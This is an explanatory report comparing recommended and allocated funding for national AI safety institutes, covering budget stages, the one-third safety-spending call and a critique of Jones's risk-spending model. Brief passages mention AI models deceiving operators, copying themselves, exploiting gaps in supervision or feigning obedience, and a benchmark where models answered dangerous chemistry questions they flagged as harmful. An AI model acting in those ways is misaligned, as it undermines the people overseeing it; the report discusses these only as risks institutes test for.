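# Public funding for national AI safety institutes: what has been recommended and what governments have allocated

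## What an AI safety institute does and how its budget is counted

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the state about them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, often supported by Britain. The British body has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026. This report calls it CAISI because most of its budget history predates the latest change.

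Recommended funding for a national AI safety institute ranges from tens of millions of dollars a year to a fixed share of all spending on AI research, and governments have usually allocated less than recommended. Knowing what the money pays for makes it easier to compare recommendations with allocations.

### What the institutes do

An AI safety institute's budget mostly pays for testing AI models. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) were central to the British, American and Japanese institutes. A developer gives the institute's staff access to a model, often before its public release, and the staff set it tasks. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists what they look for: help with cyberattacks or weapons, effects on society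 such as manipulation and bias, weak safeguards, and signs that a model could escape human control, such as by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

DualChem, a recent American chemistry test, illustrates the labour involved. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked on it with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose its 600 questions, which have both innocent and dangerous uses, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale then ran about 30 leading models on the test. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use. Such questions have to stay secret because models learn from whatever circulates widely, so testing is a recurring cost.

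In the paper that founded its institute, the UK government gave two reasons for not leaving safety testing to AI companies. Outsiders could not verify the results of tests that companies ran on their own products, and tests that involve national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

Institutes also do research and fund outside researchers. The AI Security Institute studies, among other topics, whether models behave as their makers intend (alignment) and how people could keep oversight of a model that does not (control). It has more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants to outside teams. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project, a fund it runs with partners. The partners' contributions had brought the fund's total to £27 million.

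CAISI focuses more on standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it helps industry develop voluntary standards, tests American and foreign models for capabilities that bear on national security, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation it considers burdensome. The renaming seems to have changed little in this respect, because the US Department of Commerce's earlier list of CAISI's duties began in almost the same words. Australia's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2026, focuses more on advice. It gives regulators technical information, watches for harm from AI already in use and takes part in joint tests with other countries.

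*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as unusual for a single government body to combine research, testing and guidance. This mix matters when comparing budgets, because two institutes with nearly the same name may be paying for quite different work.

What almost none of them can do is compel a company. The British institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model and does not certify any system as safe. It sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. CAISI works in the same way, through voluntary agreements such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier. CAISI assessed one from the Chinese company Z.ai in 2026.)

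The weakness of this arrangement became visible in the autumn of 2026. Reports appeared in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was over, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government also promised stronger protections that month, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British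 safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of the power to stop.

A larger budget pays for more testers, but they cannot test a model before release if the company withholds it. The European Union's AI Office is the one clear exception among these bodies, because it has the power to enforce the EU's AI Act. Some of its money pays for enforcement, which the other bodies do not do. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* argues that the office is not an AI safety institute at all.

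### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into an institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes this as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". The United States announced its own institute at the same summit. The participating governments also signed a declaration there that singled out the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, including deliberate misuse and loss of control.

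Japan followed in February 2024. The EU's AI Office and a Singaporean research centre took on similar roles in the first half of that year, and Canada announced plans. By the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, governments were more or less expected to have an institute. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), leaders supported efforts to "create or expand" such bodies. Ten countries and the European Union also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which set out the ambition of an international network. The network first met in San Francisco that November and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

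The statement of intent contains no sum of money, minimum size or formula for sharing costs. Each government decided for itself what its institute would do and how much it would spend, which partly explains why the budgets are hard to compare.

### Request, authorisation, allocation

Public money passes through stages on its way to an institute, and press reports tend to call the sum at every stage "funding".

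In an invented country whose currency is the crown, the industry ministry wants an AI safety institute and requests 60 million crowns for it in the 2027 budget. The legislature passes a law that creates the institute and permits spending of up to 40 million crowns a year for five years. Newspapers accurately report a 200-million-crown law, but the law is an authorisation, which sets a ceiling on spending and provides no money. Some months later, the legislature is looking for savings, and it allocates the institute 12 million crowns for 2027 in the annual appropriation law, which does provide money.

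Someone who read these figures in separate articles could honestly report that the institute has 60, 200 or 12 million crowns, but it can hire staff only with the 12 million. The following year the ministry has to ask again, and the legislature may give 12 million, 30 million or nothing, while the authorisation remains at 40 million. A recommended amount is not part of this process. If an expert panel had urged 100 million crowns a year, the gap between its recommendation and the 2027 funding would be 88 million, regardless of the 200 million in the headline.

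The distinction between authorising an institute and funding it matters most in the United States, where Congress decides the institute's funding each year. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies sent Congress a letter, quoted by CSIS, requesting "authorizing legislation, and the accompanying necessary resources" for the institute. The signatories evidently knew that the law alone would not provide the money. Authorisation seldom causes trouble in Britain and Australia, where ministers settle a department's budget and parliament then votes the money. People there usually confuse the total announced for several years with the amount for a single year.

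### Four ways a comparison goes wrong

That confusion appears in two overviews of the institutes from 2024, one by the Centre for Future Generations and one by Araujo and colleagues, who took most of their figures from that think tank. Both list £100 million "until 2030" for Britain beside $10 million for the United States in 2024/25. Further down its page, the Centre explains that the £100 million was an initial investment and that the government had also promised to hold yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year. Reading the £100 million as an annual budget makes the British institute look at least ten times as rich as the American one. Spreading it over the seven years to 2030 gives about £14 million a year, which wrongly suggests that the two budgets are close, because the £100 million was never the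 total for those years.

An institute is sometimes credited with its parent agency's money. CAISI is one unit within NIST, which also does other work on AI. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, wrote that CAISI had received $55 million in the spending bill for 2026, but that sum is for all of NIST's AI work. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives CAISI's own allocation as $10 million a year.

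Funding for Britain's AI taskforce covered more than the work of the institute it became. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the search for new uses of AI in public services and the strengthening of Britain's AI capabilities. Joint funds can also inflate the total. The £27 million in the Alignment Project includes partners' contributions, so counting all of it would overstate British public spending.

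Free computing and borrowed staff, by contrast, make an institute look poorer than it is. The AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing separately from its £66 million budget. The sensible entry for this access would be the rental price of the hours the institute uses, rather than zero, because an institute without such access has to pay for computing from its own budget. Adding the full £1.5 billion would overstate the institute's resources, since that is roughly what the machines are worth and the institute shares them with other users.

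Staff are even harder to trace in budgets. Australia's institute draws on technical partners at the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and at the national science agency CSIRO, both of which have their own budgets. Scale's work on DualChem also does not show up in CAISI's $10 million. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If their salaries move with them, the cost of the same work will appear in another body's accounts; if not, CAISI will be paying for staff who report elsewhere.

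Budget figures are easy to confuse because Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United States all count in dollars. The Centre for Future Generations gives Singapore's 2022 set-up grant as S$50 million, or US$37 million, and Canada has allocated C$50 million over five years. Without the country prefixes, the two grants look identical if Singapore's is given in Singapore dollars, and Singapore's looks a quarter smaller if it is given in US dollars. Ratios between budgets in different currencies also depend on the exchange rate. ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. If the British figure behind this was £66 million, the ratio holds at $1.21 to the pound, but at $1.35 it would be nearer one-ninth with both budgets unchanged.

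These errors can also combine, even when every figure comes from a published page. British and American funding look roughly equal if NIST's $55 million is compared with the British institute's £66 million a year, but Britain's looks more than ten times larger if CAISI's $10 million is compared with the taskforce's £100 million.

From here on, this report gives each amount per year in the currency of the government concerned, adds a conversion where one helps, and labels the amount as recommended, requested, authorised or allocated. Where a government has published only a total for several years, the annual figure is an average, which can hide a slow start or a steep rise. The figures exclude computing and borrowed staff, which are listed separately because their cost is seldom public.

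A gap between a recommended amount and an allocation is meaningful only if both cover the same tasks and the same period. If a panel recommends a sum for testing plus a large programme of research grants, a smaller budget for testing alone does not show a shortfall. For each country, the question is therefore how much a year anyone has recommended for testing advanced AI models, researching their risks and advising the state, how they arrived at that figure, and how much the government has allocated to its institute for the same tasks in the same year.

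## The call to spend one third of AI research money on safety

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues) called on "major tech companies and public funders" to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" (research and development) into "ensuring safety and ethical use". This is the best-known recommendation for AI safety spending, and it covers all AI research, not just institutes.

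The 24 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Insurance Journal, three of the authors had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and one was a Nobel laureate. The journal *Science* published a revised version in May 2024, which made the same one-third recommendation to the same two groups.

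### What the third would pay for

Bengio and colleagues listed five kinds of technical work:

- supervising models that are capable enough to exploit gaps in their supervision
- making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations
- understanding how models work internally
- testing models for dangerous abilities
- preparing for failures known mainly from theory, such as a model that feigns obedience

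"Ethical use" widens the category, but they did not say which work it adds.

The paper discusses government oversight separately, under national institutions and regulation, and recommends no amount or share of funding for it. An AI safety institute's research on how to test models clearly counts toward the one third, but its routine testing of new models for the government is closer to oversight. A government could therefore follow the recommendation in full and still leave its institute short of testers.

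Bengio and colleagues did not explain how they chose one third. They argued for more safety funding on the grounds that the possible harm extends to human extinction, that far more money goes into capabilities than into safety, and that more capable models will not solve some safety problems by themselves. The *Science* version of the paper added an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Bengio and colleagues also feared that AI would not allow the decades it took for climate change to be taken seriously. Jan Brauner, a co-author, complained in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the field treated safety and ethics as an afterthought.

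All of this supports spending more, and soon. None of it favours a third over a fifth or a half. The one hint about size is the phrase "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is loose, because a third for safety leaves up to twice as much for everything else. (The economist Charles Jones later tried to calculate an amount from the value of the lives at risk.)

The same fraction had appeared a few days earlier in a statement in which AI scientists asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI R&D to safety. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, reproduces the statement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, dates it to 18–20 October 2023 and lists 19 authors, six of whom also wrote the paper. The fraction seems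 more likely to be a round figure settled in discussion than the result of an unpublished calculation.

The earlier statement differs in asking governments to give at least a third of their AI research money to safety and governance work at universities and non-profit organisations. Under a literal reading, a government institute would receive that money only to pass it on as grants.

### One third in dollars and pounds

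A funder can raise safety's share of its AI research money to one third either by cutting other AI research, which slows its capability research, or by increasing its total budget. Suppose it spends 100 million a year on AI research, including 2 million on safety. If it keeps the total fixed, it must raise safety spending to about 33 million and cut other AI research by about a third, from 98 million to 67 million. If it keeps other research at 98 million, it must raise safety spending to 49 million, which brings the total to 147 million.

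For the United States, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) gives the latest official figures for AI research funding. The totals include programmes devoted to AI and the AI portion of other programmes, such as robotics and data analysis. The estimate for the 2025 fiscal year, based on enacted appropriations, was $4,191 million, a third of which is $1,397 million. The president's request for 2026 was $2,823 million, a third of which is $941 million.

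Very little of this would reach CAISI if each agency set aside a third of its own AI money. On the 2025 figures, the National Institutes of Health would set aside $422 million, the National Science Foundation $297 million, the Pentagon $285 million, and NIST, CAISI's parent, $18.5 million. NIST's share would exceed CAISI's whole budget, which NIST put at $11.0 million in 2026, slightly above the $10 million in press reports. But almost 99% of the national third would stay with other agencies, much of it in programmes that fund universities and other outside researchers. Congress could move more of it to CAISI, because the rule does not specify who gets the money.

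UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, plans to spend £244 million on targeted AI programmes in 2026/27 and £524 million in 2029/30. The AI Security Institute is funded separately, with £66 million in the 2025/26 research budget of the science ministry, DSIT. If the institute's budget stays at £66 million, the combined total for 2026/27 is £310 million. Spending a third of that on safety would mean £103 million. The institute would account for nearly two thirds of this, leaving £37 million for universities and grant programmes.

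| | Public AI research money | One third | Institute's budget | Institute as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 (estimated from appropriations) | $4,191m | $1,397m | $10m | 0.2% |
| United States, 2026 (total requested) | $2,823m | $941m | $11m | 0.4% |
| Britain, 2026/27 (UKRI plan plus institute) | £310m | £103m | £66m | 21% |
| Britain, 2029/30 (UKRI plan plus institute) | £590m | £197m | £66m | 11% |

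*The British rows hold the institute at its 2025/26 budget.*

By this measure, Britain appears to be most of the way to one third even without counting university grants, while the United States appears to be far below it. The difference is real, but the table exaggerates it because the American total includes the AI portion of medical and defence research, whereas the British total leaves out AI work in UKRI's general research budgets and UKRI's spending on large computers. Adding the £240 million that UKRI has set aside for large-scale computing in 2026/27 would cut the British institute's share from 21% to 12%.

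The table covers only the institutes, so it also cannot show how far either country is from spending the recommended third. The American figures contain no separate total for safety. One of the focus areas they list, the security and resilience of AI systems, combines research on controlling models with defence against AI-driven cyberattacks.

### What AI researchers think

Most AI researchers want more safety research, though nobody seems to have asked them how much more. The largest survey on the question is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran it in October 2023 and received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked 1,329 of them how much society should prioritize AI safety research relative to its current priority, and 70% answered more or much more.

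The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. The examples were making models easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and policy research. Some respondents saw a definition that also included work on bias. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others', which suggests that support for safety research doesn't depend much on whether the term includes present harms.

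Support for AI safety among machine learning researchers had grown before the call. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of those surveyed wanted it prioritised more, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. Part of the rise may come from a change of definition, since the later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions.

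These majorities are a weak argument for one third, because "much more" could mean raising safety from 2% of the budget to 4% or to 33%. In the 2023 survey, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, although the survey team looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found no large effect.

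Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the question in 2025 or 2026. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The closest substitute, a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covered goals rather than money. In that poll, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of human-level AI.

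O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who cite that poll in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), ran their own survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked which one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Alignment and control got 4% and existential risk 3%. These results don't contradict the 70% figure, since someone whose main worry is misinformation may still want more money for alignment. But they suggest that many of the researchers who want more "safety" have something other than extinction in mind.

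### Where the rule works and where it fails

A spending target expressed as a fraction is easy to remember and can be set without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Unlike a fixed sum, it also keeps safety research from shrinking relative to the field as budgets grow.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also offers a theoretical case for thinking in shares. It models a company that divides its computing between safety research, capability research and customers, and assumes that what the company learns about safety depends on the share of computing it devotes to the subject, not the amount. If that is right, a growing company has to keep increasing its safety work to keep learning at the same pace. But the model favours timing safety work well over giving it a constant share. A policy that did most of the safety work early, using computing that would otherwise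 have served customers, performed almost as well as the best policy tested, which could also cut capability research. Customers gave up 11.5% of their services over the period of rapid progress.

If a government sets safety funding at a third of public AI research money, that funding can fall even as the risk grows, because the risk is driven by the spending of the companies that build the models an institute tests. In the United States, the third fell by $456 million between the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request because the president asked for less AI research, not because the models had become safer. Final appropriations often exceed requests, so the actual fall may be smaller, but safety funding would still depend on public research budgets. Britain has the opposite problem, because a third of UKRI's targeted AI money more than doubles in three years, from £81 million to £175 million,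 whether or not there are enough good projects to fund.

*Expert Survey* (2025), in which researchers rated 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, indicates that there are enough topics to study but too few people with the necessary skills. It also describes considerable uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most for the effort. More money can train researchers, but not within a single budget year, so if spending rose suddenly to one third, some of the money would probably go to weaker projects or to higher salaries for the same people. Bengio and colleagues argue for acting anyway because the work has to come well before the largest risks do. That is a good reason to start early, but less clearly a reason to reach one third at once.

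Defining safety research is the harder problem. Work that makes a chatbot give fewer false answers improves both safety and the product. A company could count it under honesty or robustness, both on Bengio and colleagues' list, and come much closer to a third without changing what its engineers do. Public budgets are also hard to classify. When NIST proposed raising CAISI's budget to $28.0 million for 2027, its stated aims were faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and technological dominance. It is doubtful that all of this money would count as safety spending.

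People also disagree about which harms safety research should address. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the field of AI safety has put existential and speculative risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different groups. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar complaint about the AI Impacts survey's questions on extinction, though not about its question on research priorities. Bengio and colleagues anticipated this dispute and rejected the choice, arguing that present and future harms often share causes and remedies. That is a fair answer for research on how models reach their outputs, for example, but it does not help an official who has to choose between a study of biased hiring software and a test for self-copying models.

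An agreed list of topics would make the rule easier to apply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attempts to provide one, with input from researchers, AI developers and government representatives. Seven of the 14 members of its steering committee also co-wrote the paper proposing the one-third rule. A funder could count only projects on the listed topics, although someone would still have to decide whether each project qualified.

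No government or major AI company appears to have adopted the one-third rule. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, which announced UKRI's AI strategy in February 2026, lists "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" among six priorities but reserves no share of the money for it. The company objections that Insurance Journal reported in 2023 concerned legal liability and the cost of complying with regulation, not the one-third share. Russell's reply, that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do, did not address the share either.

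## Charles Jones's calculation of how much to spend on catastrophic AI risk

The one-third rule comes with no justification for that fraction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, based his own calculation on what Americans already pay to avoid dying. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concluded that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considered. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, put that at more than $310 billion, about 74 times what the US government spent on all AI research in 2025.

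Jones considers two kinds of catastrophe. Someone might use AI to kill on a vast scale, for instance by designing a virus, or a superintelligent AI might itself kill everyone. His calculation leaves out lesser harms.

### Covid and the value of a life

Jones begins by comparing AI risk to Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their economic activity in response. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice seems reasonable. Jones puts little weight on this analogy because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. It is also unclear how much the lost GDP reduced deaths, since 1.3 million Americans, roughly 0.4% of the population, died despite the precautions. In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28% of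 GDP at a mortality rate of 0.44%.

His other simple argument uses the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people are each willing to pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies mostly infer this value from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

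Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. This can reasonably exceed a year's GDP per head (about $85,000) because it buys protection for all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. The sum comes to $5,000 a year over two decades, or roughly 5% of GDP.

This 5% is the most that people would pay to eliminate the risk. It doesn't account for how much risk the money would remove, and Jones (2026) calls the argument incomplete for that reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of lecture slides. A second problem is that surveys and wage studies usually concern changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and nobody can keep paying in proportion once the bill exceeds their income. Jones built a model to deal with both problems.

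### The model

One person stands in for all Americans. During a period of *T* years this person has an income *y*, and divides it between consumption *c* and spending to reduce the risk, *x*. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(*x*), or the danger is over for good. The person chooses *x* to make the following sum as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

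Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the life that follows if the person survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Jones calls the calculation selfish because it gives no weight to other people's lives.

The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much satisfaction as it gains in expected life:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

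On the left is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. On the right is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, Jones rearranges the condition into

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption)

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a quick estimate, Jones uses values he considers low: 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life. The last figure is 180 because $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three values gives 1.8%.

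That answer is provisional because η and δ themselves change as spending rises. For a full solution Jones has to assume a curve that links spending to risk:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly spending reduces this removable risk. Jones sets α by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP for one year on the problem. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. Spending another year's GDP would halve the remaining removable part, lowering the total to 0.625%.

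| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Removable fraction (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10m | $5m–$15m |
| Years until the risk is realised (*T*) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Rate at which extra consumption loses its appeal (θ) | 2 | fixed |
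| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | none | none |

A θ of 2 means an extra dollar gives someone a quarter as much satisfaction once their consumption has doubled. The values Jones uses for θ, the discount factor and the value of life are conventional in economics. There is no data on φ and ξ, so he tries nearly every possible value for them.

### One case by hand

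With the assumed curve, the condition for the best spending becomes

*e*^(α*x*) = α × φδ₀ × β*V* / *u*′(*c*)

In the baseline, α is −10 × ln(1 − 0.5), or 6.93, and φδ₀ is half of 1%, or 0.005. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left today but only 30 when the risk comes due, so the 180 years of consumption shrink to 135. Ten years of discounting reduce them further, to 122. Income equals 1, so consumption is 1 − *x*, and with θ at 2, dividing by *u*′(*c*) means multiplying by (1 − *x*)². Since 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 is 4.23, the equation to solve is

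*e*^(6.93*x*) = 4.23 × (1 − *x*)²

The left side rises with spending and the right side falls, so they meet once. At *x* = 0.15 the left side is 2.83 and the right side is 3.06, so more spending is worthwhile. At 0.16 they are 3.03 and 2.98, so spending is too high. At 0.158 both are about 3.0. The best spending is therefore 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which is the same as Jones's figure. It removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% risk.

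### Other cases, and when to spend nothing

Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
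| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Risk realised after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective methods can lower the optimal spending because they achieve the same risk reduction with less money. For example, if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the optimal spending is lower than in the baseline. The last row adds a future population as large as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the total value of the lives at stake.

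To account for uncertainty in all the inputs at once, Jones drew 10 million random combinations from the ranges above. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the draws and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the maximum possible risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of draws in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

Those zeros follow from a simple test. The best spending is nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it gains, which is approximately the case when

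ξ × *T* × (value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, well above 1. If either the removable fraction or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, it would be 0.6, and the best spending would be zero. The best spending would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if the risk were large but nobody could reduce it.

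### Ten years of spending against one year of income

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. In a population of 340 million, that prevents 850,000 expected deaths at $34 million each. Returns diminish, but even the first dollars cost about $25 million per expected death prevented. The person in the model values a life at $10 million, so they should be unwilling to pay either amount.

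The cause seems to be a mix of time units. When Jones calculates the effect on the risk, he correctly counts 10% of GDP for ten years as one year's GDP. But he measures the value of life in single years of consumption and compares it with ten years of income, so the cost of the programme enters the equation at a tenth of its true size. If both sides cover ten years, the 122 becomes 12.2 and the 4.23 becomes 0.42. The left side of the equation is already 1 when spending is zero, so the two sides are never equal, and the best spending in the baseline is zero. The same formula appears in slides Jones presented in August 2025.

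This correction divides the value of life by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the 8.3% of GDP that Jones found for a risk of 0.5% actually applies to a risk of 5%. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best spending is zero for any risk below about 2.4%, so the argument should persuade only readers who think the risk is higher than that. The simulations solve the same equation, and a rough calculation suggests that most of the draws would give zero spending once the units agree.

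The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites gave a median risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but did not limit the risk to the next decade. A 5% risk over the next ten years would still support a case for spending several per cent of GDP, but people who think the risk is closer to 1%, as Jones assumes, need better evidence that spending reduces it than his baseline provides. His less formal statement that spending 1% of GDP would be worthwhile could still be right, for example if the first few billion dollars went to unusually good projects, but the model doesn't establish it.

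### What a small institute would have to achieve

A model of national income is of little use for assessing an institute as small as CAISI, which has about $10 million a year. A more useful quantity is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the chance of death at which a budget's benefits equal its cost. The two calculations below are this report's own illustrations, not Jones's.

If a life is valued at $10 million, an AI safety institute that spends $10 million a year is worth its budget if it prevents one expected death a year. In a population of about 340 million Americans, that means lowering each person's chance of dying that year by 1 in 340 million. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% over ten years, or about 0.1% a year, the institute would need to reduce that annual risk by one part in 340,000.

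The British AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. British departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, the order of magnitude the government uses to appraise road schemes. The institute therefore breaks even if it prevents 33 expected deaths a year. In a population of some 69 million, that lowers each person's yearly risk of dying by about 1 in 2.1 million, or one part in 2,100 of a 0.1% yearly risk. This threshold is still very small, but it is about 160 times the American one because the British budget is larger, the population is smaller and the official value of a life is lower.

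A low break-even threshold doesn't show that the money works, because it is calculated only from a budget, a population and a value of life. An institute that spent £66 million and achieved nothing would have the same threshold. To meet it, an institute has to find a danger that the developer had missed, the developer has to act on the finding, and the danger has to be one that would otherwise have killed people. No one has measured how often that happens. On Jones's baseline curve, $10 million would prevent about 0.4 expected deaths, less than half of what the American institute needs to break even.

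A programme that passes the test may also not deserve the money, because many programmes can pass it. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimated that people would give up 10% or more of their annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. They also studied how the possible deaths from one catastrophe affect what it is worth paying to avoid another. If avoiding each of ten separate dangers were worth 10% of consumption when considered alone, paying that much for all ten would use up all of people's consumption.

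### Does the money reduce the risk?

The main weakness in Jones's model is its assumption that more spending always reduces risk. Spending can increase risk if safety research also improves AI capabilities, or if a clean test result from an institute gives a developer false confidence.

Jones replies that he does not need to know precisely how effective the spending is. His simulations give equal weight to every level of effectiveness, from almost none to almost complete, and average the results. But equal weighting means assuming that, on average, spending a year's GDP eliminates about half of the removable risk, and nobody has evidence for or against that.

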